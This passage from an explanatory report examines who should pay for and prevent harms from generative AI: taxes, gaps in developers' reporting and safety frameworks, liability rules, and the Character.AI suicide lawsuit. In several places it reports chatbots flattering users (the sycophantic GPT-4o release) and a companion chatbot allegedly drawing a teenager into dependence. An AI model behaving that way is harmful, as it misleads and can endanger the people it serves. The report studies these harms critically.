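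Taxes have practical advantages. Governments already have staff to collect and audit them, and the revenue could compensate people or pay for oversight. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due to receive at most $10 million for 2026, so even a small levy on the industry could make a large difference. But unless the law reserves the money for such purposes, politicians can spend it on something else.

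Politics may also weaken the tax before it starts. Faivre and Cen warn that a few rich companies can lobby for exemptions, while the people a tax would help are scattered and poorly organised. Each of these people has little at stake, which is why they are hard to organise and rarely sue. Faivre and Cen draw mainly on economic theory and on taxes in other industries, such as tobacco, so how well an AI tax would work is still largely a prediction.

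### Ordinary change and elected governments

Some of these effects may not require anyone to pay compensation. When software makes translation cheaper, translators lose income and their customers save money. Carmakers did not compensate the owners of stables, and an economy would change very slowly if companies had to compensate every trade their products replaced. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers "is not itself an externality". Language also changes without AI, as the conference papers show, and a trend toward longer words harms nobody.

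The objection is much weaker for harms to people outside the bargain. In the United States, taxes on wages help fund retirement and health care. A firm that replaces an employee with AI stops paying those taxes, just as the former employee may need public support. So the tax system gives the firm an extra reason to replace her, even if the AI is no better at the job. A government could remove that advantage without deciding that automation is bad. If AI displaced workers in many occupations at once, they could also have nowhere to use their skills, which is a more serious problem than the decline of one trade.

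There is also good reason to let governments, rather than developers, decide questions such as how much job loss to accept or who should pay for a new power line. A developer that withheld a translation tool to protect translators would be making social policy for millions of people who had not elected it, including patients who need a doctor to understand them. A government can weigh those interests, help the translators with public funds, and be voted out if people dislike the result. It can also set binding rules for every developer at once, as the EU has begun to do for systemic risks from the most advanced models.

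Governments need information that AI companies hold. Officials in Ohio cannot plan a power grid without knowing how much electricity data centres expect to use, and a labour ministry cannot prepare for lost jobs without knowing which tasks AI is taking over. Developers also influence government decisions through lobbying. A company that says elected governments should decide has little excuse for withholding its usage figures from them, or for refusing to pay its share once they have decided.

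## What developers measure, report and study

Li and colleagues inferred developers' motives from who gets hurt, but looking at what developers do is a more direct test. If they have little reason to prevent harm that costs them nothing, they should also have little reason to measure it, publish figures on it or pay people to study it. Their own documents and papers support this prediction much better for some harms than for others.

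### Reports published with a new model

A company that releases a model usually publishes test results with it, in a document often called a model card or system card. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 186 models published at release and collected 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers looked for seven subjects and scored the detail on each from 0 to 3. No mention scored 0, a vague mention 1, concrete results with little explanation 2, and a test explained well enough for readers to understand 3.

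Outside evaluations averaged 2.64 and developers' own reports averaged 0.77. The second figure seems to include reports published some time after release, which tended to be fuller. What developers published at release averaged only about 0.56, and companies alone, without universities, non-profits and governments, averaged the same.

The comparison favors outside studies because a developer gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, while an outside study is counted only if it evaluated something. About two-thirds of the developers' scores at release were zeros. On the subjects they did report, developers averaged about 1.7, so missing subjects account for more than half of the gap and thin reporting accounts for the rest.

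| Subject | Releases that mention it | Outside evaluations in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive or culturally sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost of the model | 46% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

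The last row concerns the people who label training data and screen out disturbing material. Only 15 of the 186 releases (8.06%) mentioned them. Outsiders could not fill the gap because they don't know whom the developer hired or what it paid.

Reporting has also become less detailed. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 1.25 across all subjects, while the 22 released in the second quarter of 2025 averaged 0.28. The average rose to 0.66 for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025, but the average for environmental reporting, which had already fallen from 2.25 to 0.27, fell further to 0.18.

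Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies, which matters because each quarter had so few models that a handful of secretive newcomers could lower the average. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Scores also differed widely between companies. Google averaged 1.30, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI, the maker of Grok, scored zero on every subject across three releases.

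These scores measure only what companies publish, so a company that tested a model thoroughly and kept the results to itself would score zero. They also leave out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as loss of trust or growing inequality. The study therefore mostly covers the capability layer, along with some costs of building and running the model. Weidinger and colleagues wanted developers to lead the testing at that layer, but even there the usual report leaves out most subjects.

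### What prompts an evaluation

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models, five of them at for-profit companies. One of the five said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This account is close to what the model of the developer's choice predicts, though it comes from one person.

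The interviews also help explain why offensive content gets so much attention. An academic said that companies worry about their reputations and already include toxic output in their risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputational damage. A customer can post a screenshot of a chatbot using a racial slur, but may never find out that she gets slightly worse answers because of her dialect. Another interviewee said that offensive content is easier to define and measure, at least once the tester has chosen which culture's standards to apply.

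A company employee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" and blamed the political climate. Another called the environment a "touchy subject" and said companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

Universities and non-profits also release models and have less commercial interest to protect. For reporting on environmental costs, academic developers averaged 1.50 and non-profits 1.33, against 0.59 for companies. This is consistent with commercial interests discouraging disclosure. On bias, however, companies averaged 0.76, non-profits 0.50 and academics 0.38. The data include only 12 non-profit and eight academic models, so the difference on bias could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that being commercial makes developers report less on bias.

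### What researchers choose to study

Companies also publish research papers, which can cover harms that a model card leaves out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities produced between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with high-stakes uses and risks of released products, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion.

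Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these topics. The universities reached only 6%, which is awkward for a purely commercial explanation. Both figures are shares of all generative AI papers, after the researchers had divided each paper among its authors' institutions. The counts for individual topics are more informative:

| Topic | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
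|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as invented facts | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |

Companies studied accuracy at twice the rate universities did, and misinformation at about a third of the universities' rate. This fits the economic argument well, since invented facts annoy paying customers while misinformation often harms strangers. But companies and universities neglected flattery and persuasion about equally, and Strauss and colleagues found no paper from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. If commercial motives were the only obstacle, we would expect university researchers to have studied these subjects already.

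But universities are an imperfect comparison, because companies influence what academics can study. A company can see how millions of people use its chatbot, while outsiders rely on press reports and old or incomplete chat logs. Strauss and colleagues also blame a school of thought that treats the model itself as the main danger and focuses on unlikely catastrophes. They trace its influence on company and university research centres but do not measure how much it changed what researchers studied.

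The keyword search was also crude. A paper counted as medical only if it contained a word such as "hospital" or "clinician", so the search could miss a study of a chatbot's health advice. Papers on reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developers wanted, counted as behavioural even if they had nothing to do with influencing people. The collection ends in March 2025, before most of the experiments on flattery and attachment described earlier.

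A later count suggests that the neglect continued, at least in technical research. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on harm to thinking or mental health. More than 2,000 dealt with AI safety of some kind. Across the four years they examined, they found no papers on people losing skills through reliance on AI and only two on addiction. They also searched the documents that seven developers published with their models from 2022 to 2025. The developers covered discrimination and harmful content from the start but gave far less attention to these effects on users.

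Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords did not include "sycophancy", so the true number is probably higher than ten. Research on lost skills also tends to appear elsewhere. For example, they cite a medical journal's study of doctors whose colonoscopies got worse after they got used to AI assistance. So the people studying these harms are mostly not the ones who know how to change a model.

### What the safety frameworks track

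A developer's safety framework matters more than its papers in that it can stop a release. It sets out which dangers the company tests for and what the company will do if a model proves capable of them. The leading companies' frameworks focus on severe harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Persuasion is the main user-level danger they have covered, and that coverage has been uneven over time.

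The first, trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework made persuasion one of four risk categories, each graded from "low" to "critical". Fortune (2025) reports that the company had promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three other categories. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures affect how a released model behaves and how people use it, but they do not replace a threshold that could keep the model from being released.

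Ten days after that update, the company finished rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Tests under the old persuasion category might not have caught the sycophancy, because they measure whether a model changes people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what people already think.

In May 2026, OpenAI addressed manipulation again in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets a Californian law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks. For each of the other three, OpenAI defines three tiers, with examples of what a model at each tier could do, and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory".

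OpenAI removed a risk from its voluntary framework and then put it back in one written for regulators, which is some of the clearest evidence for Li and colleagues' view that outside pressure matters. But the rules led to little more than the risk being listed. OpenAI (2026) still describes the older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

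OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its caution. It thinks monitoring a released product will often catch manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. A covert political campaign may show up as a group of accounts behaving alike, which no test of the model alone would reveal. But a company looking for such campaigns may not notice one lonely person becoming dependent on a chatbot.

Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The first version (Google DeepMind, 2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's use in AI research. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the critical level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls this level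 exploratory and applies it only to people who misuse a model. A companion chatbot that makes its own users dependent would fall outside it, even if the chatbot worked as its maker intended.

Google told Axios that its new evaluations for manipulation include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The following March, Google DeepMind (2026) published a method in which researchers record people's views on a subject, then randomly assign them to explicit steering by a model, less explicit steering, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, the researchers check whether people's attitudes have changed and what they do. They measure both how well a model manipulates people and its tendency to try.

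Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, so it too is a poor fit for everyday flattery and dependence. These frameworks fit harm spread across society even less well. OpenAI's criteria for severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. In the earlier example of a billion people checking what they read, the losses reach $1 billion, but no single incident causes them.

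A harm that is missing from a framework may still get attention elsewhere. Google says its other safety practices cover other risks, and Anthropic's work on flattery in relationship advice shows that a company can study and reduce an everyday harm without treating it as a catastrophe. But when a framework omits a harm, users lose a commitment, made before anyone knows the test results, about when the company will hold a model back.

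### What companies publish voluntarily

Developers have voluntarily published some of the best evidence on the user and societal layers. OpenAI helped run the trial that linked heavy use of ChatGPT with loneliness, and Google published the energy and water figures for its Gemini prompts. These examples show that companies sometimes look for harm even when the law does not require it.

Developers' data on ordinary use are especially valuable. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe surveys, based mainly on anonymous Reddit posts, that ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI in 2025. OpenAI could examine actual use, and its report with the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, found that practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78% of ChatGPT use. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. The categories don't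 match exactly, since a request for practical guidance may also be a request for emotional support. Even so, the company's figures are a better guide than the Reddit ranking to how much to worry about companion chatbots.

Anthropic publishes an Economic Index on how people use Claude for different kinds of work, which is the sort of information a labour ministry needs. It also built Clio, a tool for studying conversations while protecting users' privacy. As of a 2025 paper by Strauss and colleagues, Clio covered people using Anthropic's own app but not businesses that built products on its model, so it missed many of the settings in which the public used Claude.

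A company that publishes voluntarily also chooses the subject, the timing and the interpretation. Chalkidis and Søgaard object that OpenAI, in its usage report, treats it as a gain when chatbots cheaply replace human contact and services, without considering whether losing the human contact does harm. A late report cannot help anyone choose a model, and Reuel and colleagues found that fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. A company may also be open about one harm but not others. Anthropic has published unflattering figures on sycophancy, yet it scored zero for reporting environmental costs across all nine of its releases in the study.

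### Why so much is missing

The simplest innocent explanation for the gaps in developers' reporting, that nobody knows how to measure these harms, accounts for only some of them. It works best for slow effects on users, which a tester may have to follow across many conversations. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that both researchers and companies prefer problems on which they can show quick progress. The explanation also works fairly well for privacy, but it cannot explain the collapse in environmental reporting, because several developers had published detailed figures by 2022 and later stopped. Companies also don't need a new scientific method to report how many moderators they employ and what they pay them.

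An interviewee at a small non-profit cited lack of staff, which is believable for an organization that size but much less so for the richest companies. BigScience, an academic project, averaged 0.86, higher than OpenAI or Anthropic. When a large company has nobody to study a harm, it has usually chosen to employ people for other work.

The political climate does not explain the overall pattern in average scores for bias. They fell from 0.87 to 0.23 between the second and third quarters of 2024, before Donald Trump won that year's election. In the third quarter of 2025, after he had taken office, they rose to 1.09, their highest since early 2023. The mix of models changed from quarter to quarter, so politics could still have made particular American companies more reluctant to discuss bias, as one of their employees said.

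Fear of lawsuits is harder to dismiss. If a company records a harm and keeps selling the product, the record is evidence that it could foresee the damage, and foresight is part of what makes someone to blame. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy about usage records an economically rational response to competition and the risk of being sued. But fear of lawsuits does not explain why companies study invented facts more than universities do, when these have already caused trouble in court, or why companies have largely stopped reporting environmental harms, which are much harder to sue over.

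The commercial explanation covers more of these cases than the others do. Developers pay most attention to offensive output and invented facts, which can drive customers away, and say little about moderators' working conditions, which rarely do. But it does not explain why universities neglect flattery and addiction, or why companies that sell much the same product differ. The other explanations probably apply as well. A harm that is hard to measure, embarrassing to disclose and irrelevant to sales is very unlikely to appear in a model card.

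The explanations also call for different remedies. Reuel et al. and Strauss et al. both suggest safe harbours, which would protect companies from some of the legal consequences of honest disclosure. If companies stay quiet because they fear lawsuits, safe harbours should produce more reports. If they stay quiet because they gain nothing from reporting, safe harbours will change very little unless somebody also requires them to report.

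## Dividing duties among developers, deployers, users and the state

A law requiring developers to report a harm would not settle who has to prevent it. If a bank builds a chatbot on another company's model and a customer loses money by following its advice, the developer, the bank and the customer could each have done something to avoid the loss. Lawyers and economists use several rules to decide which of them should be responsible, and different rules can lead to different answers.

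### Five rules for assigning a duty

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In an invented example, a developer could make its model less flattering for $10 million, and each company that builds on the model could get the same result with a $200,000 filter. If 200 companies need the filter, they would spend $40 million in total, so the developer should act. If flattery does damage in only ten of the companies' products, the filters would cost $2 million, so those ten companies should act instead.

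A second approach gives the duty to whoever has control. The developer controls the training, the deployer the system prompt, and the user the request. Another gives it to whoever has the relevant knowledge, because nobody can guard against a danger they cannot foresee. Weidinger and colleagues propose something close to this, dividing testing largely by expertise.

One can also argue that whoever benefits from generative AI should be responsible for the harm it does. Li and colleagues describe an imbalance between users' gains and other people's losses, so on this view users would owe those people something, and so would the companies that charge the users.

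Finally, the duty can go to whoever is able to pay. In the classic argument for this, Justice Roger Traynor of California's Supreme Court wrote in 1944 that a manufacturer can insure itself against injuries and spread the cost among its customers, which an injured person cannot do. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, think this reasoning also applies to most AI companies. Ability to pay is a better guide to compensation than to prevention, since charging a rich company for harm it could not have stopped does not make anything safer.

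### Three cases

The table applies these rules to a chatbot that flatters its users, a sexual deepfake someone makes with a company's image generator, and the flood of machine-written stories that led magazine editors to close submissions.

| Rule | Flattering chatbot | Sexual deepfake | Flood of synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest prevention | Developer, by changing the training once | User, who only has to stop; failing that, the company running the generator | Possibly the magazines, by limiting submissions |
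| Control | Developer over the model, deployer over its instructions | User over the request, company over the filters | Each sender over their own stories, nobody over the total |
| Knowledge | Developer and deployer, who can study usage | User about this picture, company about the pattern of abuse | Magazines about the total, developers about their own share |
| Benefit | Companies that keep the customer, and the user who enjoys it | User, and the company if the feature attracts customers | Senders and developers |
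| Ability to pay | Developer or a large deployer | Company, since the user may be a teenager | Developers jointly, or the state |

Most of the rules make the companies responsible for harm from the flattering chatbot. The user enjoys the flattery and could stop using the chatbot, but people in Cheng and colleagues' experiment often mistook the flattery for objectivity, so they were badly placed to protect themselves.

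In the deepfake case, the user can have a duty not to request the picture, and the company can have a duty to refuse the request. Criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible, as the online journal Just Security notes, and this user knows what he is doing. But a duty on the user alone will do little to stop someone who wants to make the picture and doesn't expect to get caught.

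If the only test is who can prevent a harm most cheaply, the duty can also fall on the victim. In a hypothetical case from Nguyen and colleagues, a fraudster clones a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fakes her kidnapping. Staying off TikTok would have cost her no money, but giving up an ordinary part of life is also a loss. Calabresi himself held that accident law must be both just and inexpensive.

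Duties are hardest to divide for the flood of AI-generated text. A magazine can cap submissions or charge a fee, but that also keeps out honest new writers. A developer can't tell which of its chatbot's stories will be submitted to magazines. Kolt (2024) argues that policymakers have a responsibility to address societal-scale risks from AI and doubts that market forces will deal with them. The state may be the only party that can act on the total volume of text, for example by making all developers share the cost of checking submissions.

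### Where experts put the responsibility

AI experts assign most of the responsibility to developers and governments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 of them in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons. The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily").

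Experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also received a 4 or 5 for most risks. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it mostly received a 2 or 3, and the experts rated users as at most moderately responsible. Yet the experts considered users and affected people the most vulnerable. One wrote that affected people lack the "agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risk.

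The experts agreed that developers bear responsibility even when someone else uses AI maliciously. One compared AI to social media, where individuals share misinformation but the platform is the best place to intervene.

We can't tell from these ratings which rule the experts were applying. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a 5 could mean that developers ought to act, that they are able to, or that they contribute most to the harm. Several of the risks are also potential catastrophes, and a deployer or user may act too late to prevent them. That reasoning is less convincing for a companion app, because its deployer can quickly change the app's personality.

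Governments received a high rating even though they have been active. According to *Mapping AI Policy*, American state lawmakers introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. But a government can pass many laws without making clear which company has to do what.

### Developer or deployer

People from industry, government and universities discussed that question at a meeting in Singapore. Norhashim reports in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that they compared developers with suppliers in other industries. If a model is like a raw material, its developer answers for its general quality but not for each product made from it. If it is more like a component, such as a car's brakes, the developer may have to answer when the finished product fails.

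Which of these comparisons fits depends on how much the developer designs and how much others can find out about the model. A developer that makes important design choices, and alone knows the model's flaws, resembles a component maker. The participants thought that publishing a model's inner workings might reduce its developer's liability, because deployers could then inspect it. They also compared developers with universities, which don't answer for what their graduates do. That comparison is much less helpful, because a model, unlike a graduate, can't be sued or sent to prison.

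Developers and deployers can divide some of these duties by contract. Norhashim describes banks that negotiate terms with developers because the law holds the banks directly liable for failures and bias in their AI systems. A legal duty on a deployer can therefore lead to obligations for the developer too, if the deployer has enough bargaining power. A small firm may have to accept the developer's terms. A contract between two companies also only determines how they share the cost of harm to a third party, who gets no compensation from it unless the law already makes one of them liable to her.

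A 2026 Colorado statute, which Nguyen and colleagues describe, divides fault for certain discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed.

The Singapore report recommends sharing responsibility at every stage, from invention to use. Google's charitable arm funded the meeting behind the report, and shared responsibility suits developers. But the report also says developers should be open about their models' limitations, and it raises the possibility of mandatory audits.

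### How a weak duty can lower safety

Dividing duties badly can make a product less safe than imposing no duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) demonstrates this with a mathematical model of two companies. A general developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it, for example into a medical chatbot.

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The developer then builds in some amount of safety, g, which the specialist either raises to the final level, s, or leaves unchanged. If either company withdraws, neither earns anything.

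In the simplest version, revenue equals s, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: ½s − g²

Specialist: ½s − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety level is therefore 0.50.

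Suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.40 from the specialist alone. The product is already safer than that, yet the rule cuts its safety by a fifth, because the developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.40 by itself. The developer's revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.20, but it no longer spends 0.0625 on safety, so its profit rises. The specialist's profit shrinks to 0.04, which is still better than withdrawing.

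The same formulas, with the revenue still split equally, give these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.30 for the specialist | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
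| 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A safety minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe, because the developer then does better by no longer investing. Below that range, the developer still does better by investing. A much stricter minimum doubles the product's safety but eliminates the specialist's profit. Suitable minimums for both companies make the product just as safe, and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each company would willingly do more if it could trust the other to do the same, and the law requires both to do so. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why companies sometimes call for regulation.

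They prove that in this simple version some weak minimum will backfire however the companies divide the revenue, unless one of them takes it all. But the damage can be small. In their worked example, where the companies can renegotiate the split, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, while the developer's share of the revenue rises from half to 88%. If the developer's share stayed fixed at a tenth, only minimums between 0.475 and 0.50 would backfire.

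The model assumes that both companies know each other's costs, that neither can break the rules and stay in business, and that the specialist deploying the AI system can't remove safety the developer has built in. In reality, a deployer can write a system prompt that makes a safe AI system unsafe. The simple version of the model also assumes that safer products earn more. This assumption matters because a weak rule can only backfire if the developer was already investing in safety and could cut back. Hospitals will pay for a chatbot that invents fewer facts, so a weak rule could reduce safety there. A developer whose customers want to make fake nude images of strangers may have been spending almost nothing on preventing it, so a weak rule might leave little safety spending to cut.

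Nobody has yet shown that an actual AI rule backfired in this way. A developer that sells one model to thousands of businesses might also hesitate to make it less safe because a few of them face a new rule. In the paper's example with three specialists, two of the products became less safe, but the rule applied to all three. The paper's model is still a good reason to check what the developer will do before putting a duty on deployers alone.

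### The general-purpose defence

Many people in the AI industry want duties to fall on deployers and users because a general-purpose model has so many uses. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2024) quotes, argues that a model's creator, like the maker of a word processor, cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If creators were liable, he says, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such tools. He would instead regulate risky applications in fields such as health care and criminal justice.

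Ball compares AI to the telephone network. If a fraudster cheats thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He thinks AI developers deserve similar protection because the whole economy will come to depend on their technology.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong largely downstream of the model, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or for fraud. Email filters, for example, already catch fraudulent messages. Downstream defences work well when harmful content has to pass through a filter that somebody maintains, but badly when a boy shows a fake nude to his classmates on his own phone.

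In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find it puzzling that a technology's good uses should excuse its maker from answering for the bad ones. They identify six factors that explain when this defence is persuasive, so on their account a company can't defend itself just by calling its product general-purpose.

Nobody can build a general tool that is incapable of harm. The computer scientist Ed Felten called the hope of building one the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that a toaster can't design a bioweapon, but it can't do much besides make toast. No single method will block every harmful use of an AI system without destroying the flexibility that makes it useful.

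This is a good argument against making developers guarantee that nobody will misuse their models, but not against requiring reasonable precautions. The same paper accepts that developers can constrain particular uses. Grok, for example, could refuse to undress people in photographs and still write poems and computer code.

The telephone comparison has a similar weakness. A phone company carries the fraudster's words, but an image generator makes the picture, using a model whose developer chose the training data and decided which requests it should refuse. Generality can even strengthen the case for a duty because, as Saeri and colleagues point out, one safeguard in a general-purpose model can reduce many kinds of harm at once.

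The strength of the defence therefore depends on the harm. It is weak for flattery, which comes from the developer's training and carries over into many products that use the model. It is much stronger for the flood of stories, because each one is harmless by itself and looks like something an honest user might want. Deepfakes fall in between, because the image generator has many legitimate uses but digitally undressing a stranger is a specific and foreseeable abuse.

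Lawmakers still have to write rules that suit general-purpose AI. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that many regulatory tools date from when each AI system did one job, and that some of the assumptions behind them fail for general-purpose systems. For example, a regulator can ask how accurate a tumour detector is, but no single equivalent question exists for a chatbot.

### Shifting duties to users

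Companies also pass duties to users through terms of service that forbid misuse, warnings that the AI makes mistakes, and campaigns to teach people how AI works. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing in 2025 that the company wanted to give adults a lot of freedom and "trust them to be responsible with the tool".

There is a reasonable case for holding users partly responsible. They decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, and some of them intend harm. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, argue that developers cannot deal with misuse alone because users help to shape how a system behaves. If companies paid for every mistake, users would also have less reason to check the output, even where they already have a duty to do so, as lawyers do with their citations.

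But terms of service are a weak way to create such a duty. Percy and d'Avila Garcez say that people rarely read them and that companies keep changing them and hardly ever monitor or enforce them. They want companies to do more than publish rules, for example by adding warnings, time-outs and other obstacles to misuse. Whether a user's breach of the terms protects the company in court is a separate question.

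Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) object in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that warnings leave users to fix a problem the company created. ChatGPT tells people to check important information, but it presents its mistakes as confidently as its correct answers. Replika warned users that its companion was not equipped to give advice, yet as of November 2025 the company had no effective system for checking their ages.

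Checking AI output is also harder than it sounds. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare finding errors in polished AI text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph. They imagine a therapist who supervises several chatbots at once and has to step in when one raises an alarm. She takes the blame if a patient is harmed, although she has little power to prevent it. A duty to check makes sense only for someone with the time, skill and information to do it.

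Maitra and colleagues also fear that blaming individuals crowds out political action, as they say it has with climate change. Their evidence comes from research into climate debates, and AI may be different because lawmakers have paid attention to it. They accept that users bear some responsibility. Their doubts about literacy campaigns are more convincing. Teaching people how chatbots work may help someone who wants accurate medical advice, but it won't help a woman whose colleague wants a fake nude of her, or discourage him from making one.

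If the law doesn't say who answers for what an AI system does, some of the blame may shift to users and victims. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented cases and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

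When participants divided the blame again and could no longer blame the system, some of its share moved to the victim or the user in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed it. Often people scaled up everyone else's share in proportion, but in 27% of the verdicts the victim or user took on more than that would explain. In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant first gave the victim 10%, the user 35%, the deployer 40% and the system 15%. On the second attempt, the victim got 25% and the user 45%, while the deployer's share fell to 30% even though its own product could no longer be blamed.

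No comparison group divided the fault twice without the new instruction, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Real jurors also discuss a case before they decide. But the law could prevent such a shift by adding the system's share to the deployer's, much as it can make an employer pay for an employee's wrong.

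## Lawsuits as a means of enforcement

In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) searched court files and attorneys general's websites and found that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Only one case had produced a substantive ruling by then. Megan Garcia brought it against Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024.

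### What Garcia had to show

According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer spent ten months talking to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*, fell in love with one of them, and withdrew from family and school. His mother sued the company behind the chatbots, its two founders, and Google. The founders had left Google to start the company, and Google later hired them back.

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge ruling on such a request assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim. In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let all but one of the claims proceed.

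Garcia first had to show a duty of care. In Florida, people are normally liable for someone else's suicide only if they had a legal duty to prevent it, as a hospital does for a patient in its custody. Garcia conceded that nobody had custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and who can control that risk. Conway found that the complaint alleged enough to meet that test. For example, the complaint said Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words, and that Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot.

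The plaintiff also had to show that the app was a defective product, because strict liability covers products and the company called its app a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, even when a violent video game allegedly inspired a killing. Conway distinguished the app's design from its content and held that Character.AI was a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks or of any way to exclude indecent material. The complaint also listed the characters' human mannerisms as a design fault.

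That line is clear for a missing age check but much less clear for a mannerism, because a chatbot that stutters or insists it is a real person does so in words. Flattery raises the same difficulty, because it results from training but users see it only as text.

Plaintiffs must also prove causation. Conway accepted for the time being that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that the defects probably caused her son's death, which is difficult when a harm can have many causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100,000 users would have a mental health crisis in a given year anyway, and a chatbot raises this to 12. Among 100 million users, 12,000 would have a crisis, 2,000 of them because of the chatbot. Each of the 12,000 could show only a one-in-six chance that the chatbot caused their crisis, so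 on statistics alone, all of them would lose. If the chatbot raised the rate to 25 instead, the chance would be 60%, and all 25,000 would win, including 10,000 who would have had a crisis anyway.

Chat logs can help with this problem because they show what the chatbot told a particular person and when. The lung cancer patient in Shavell's example has no such record.

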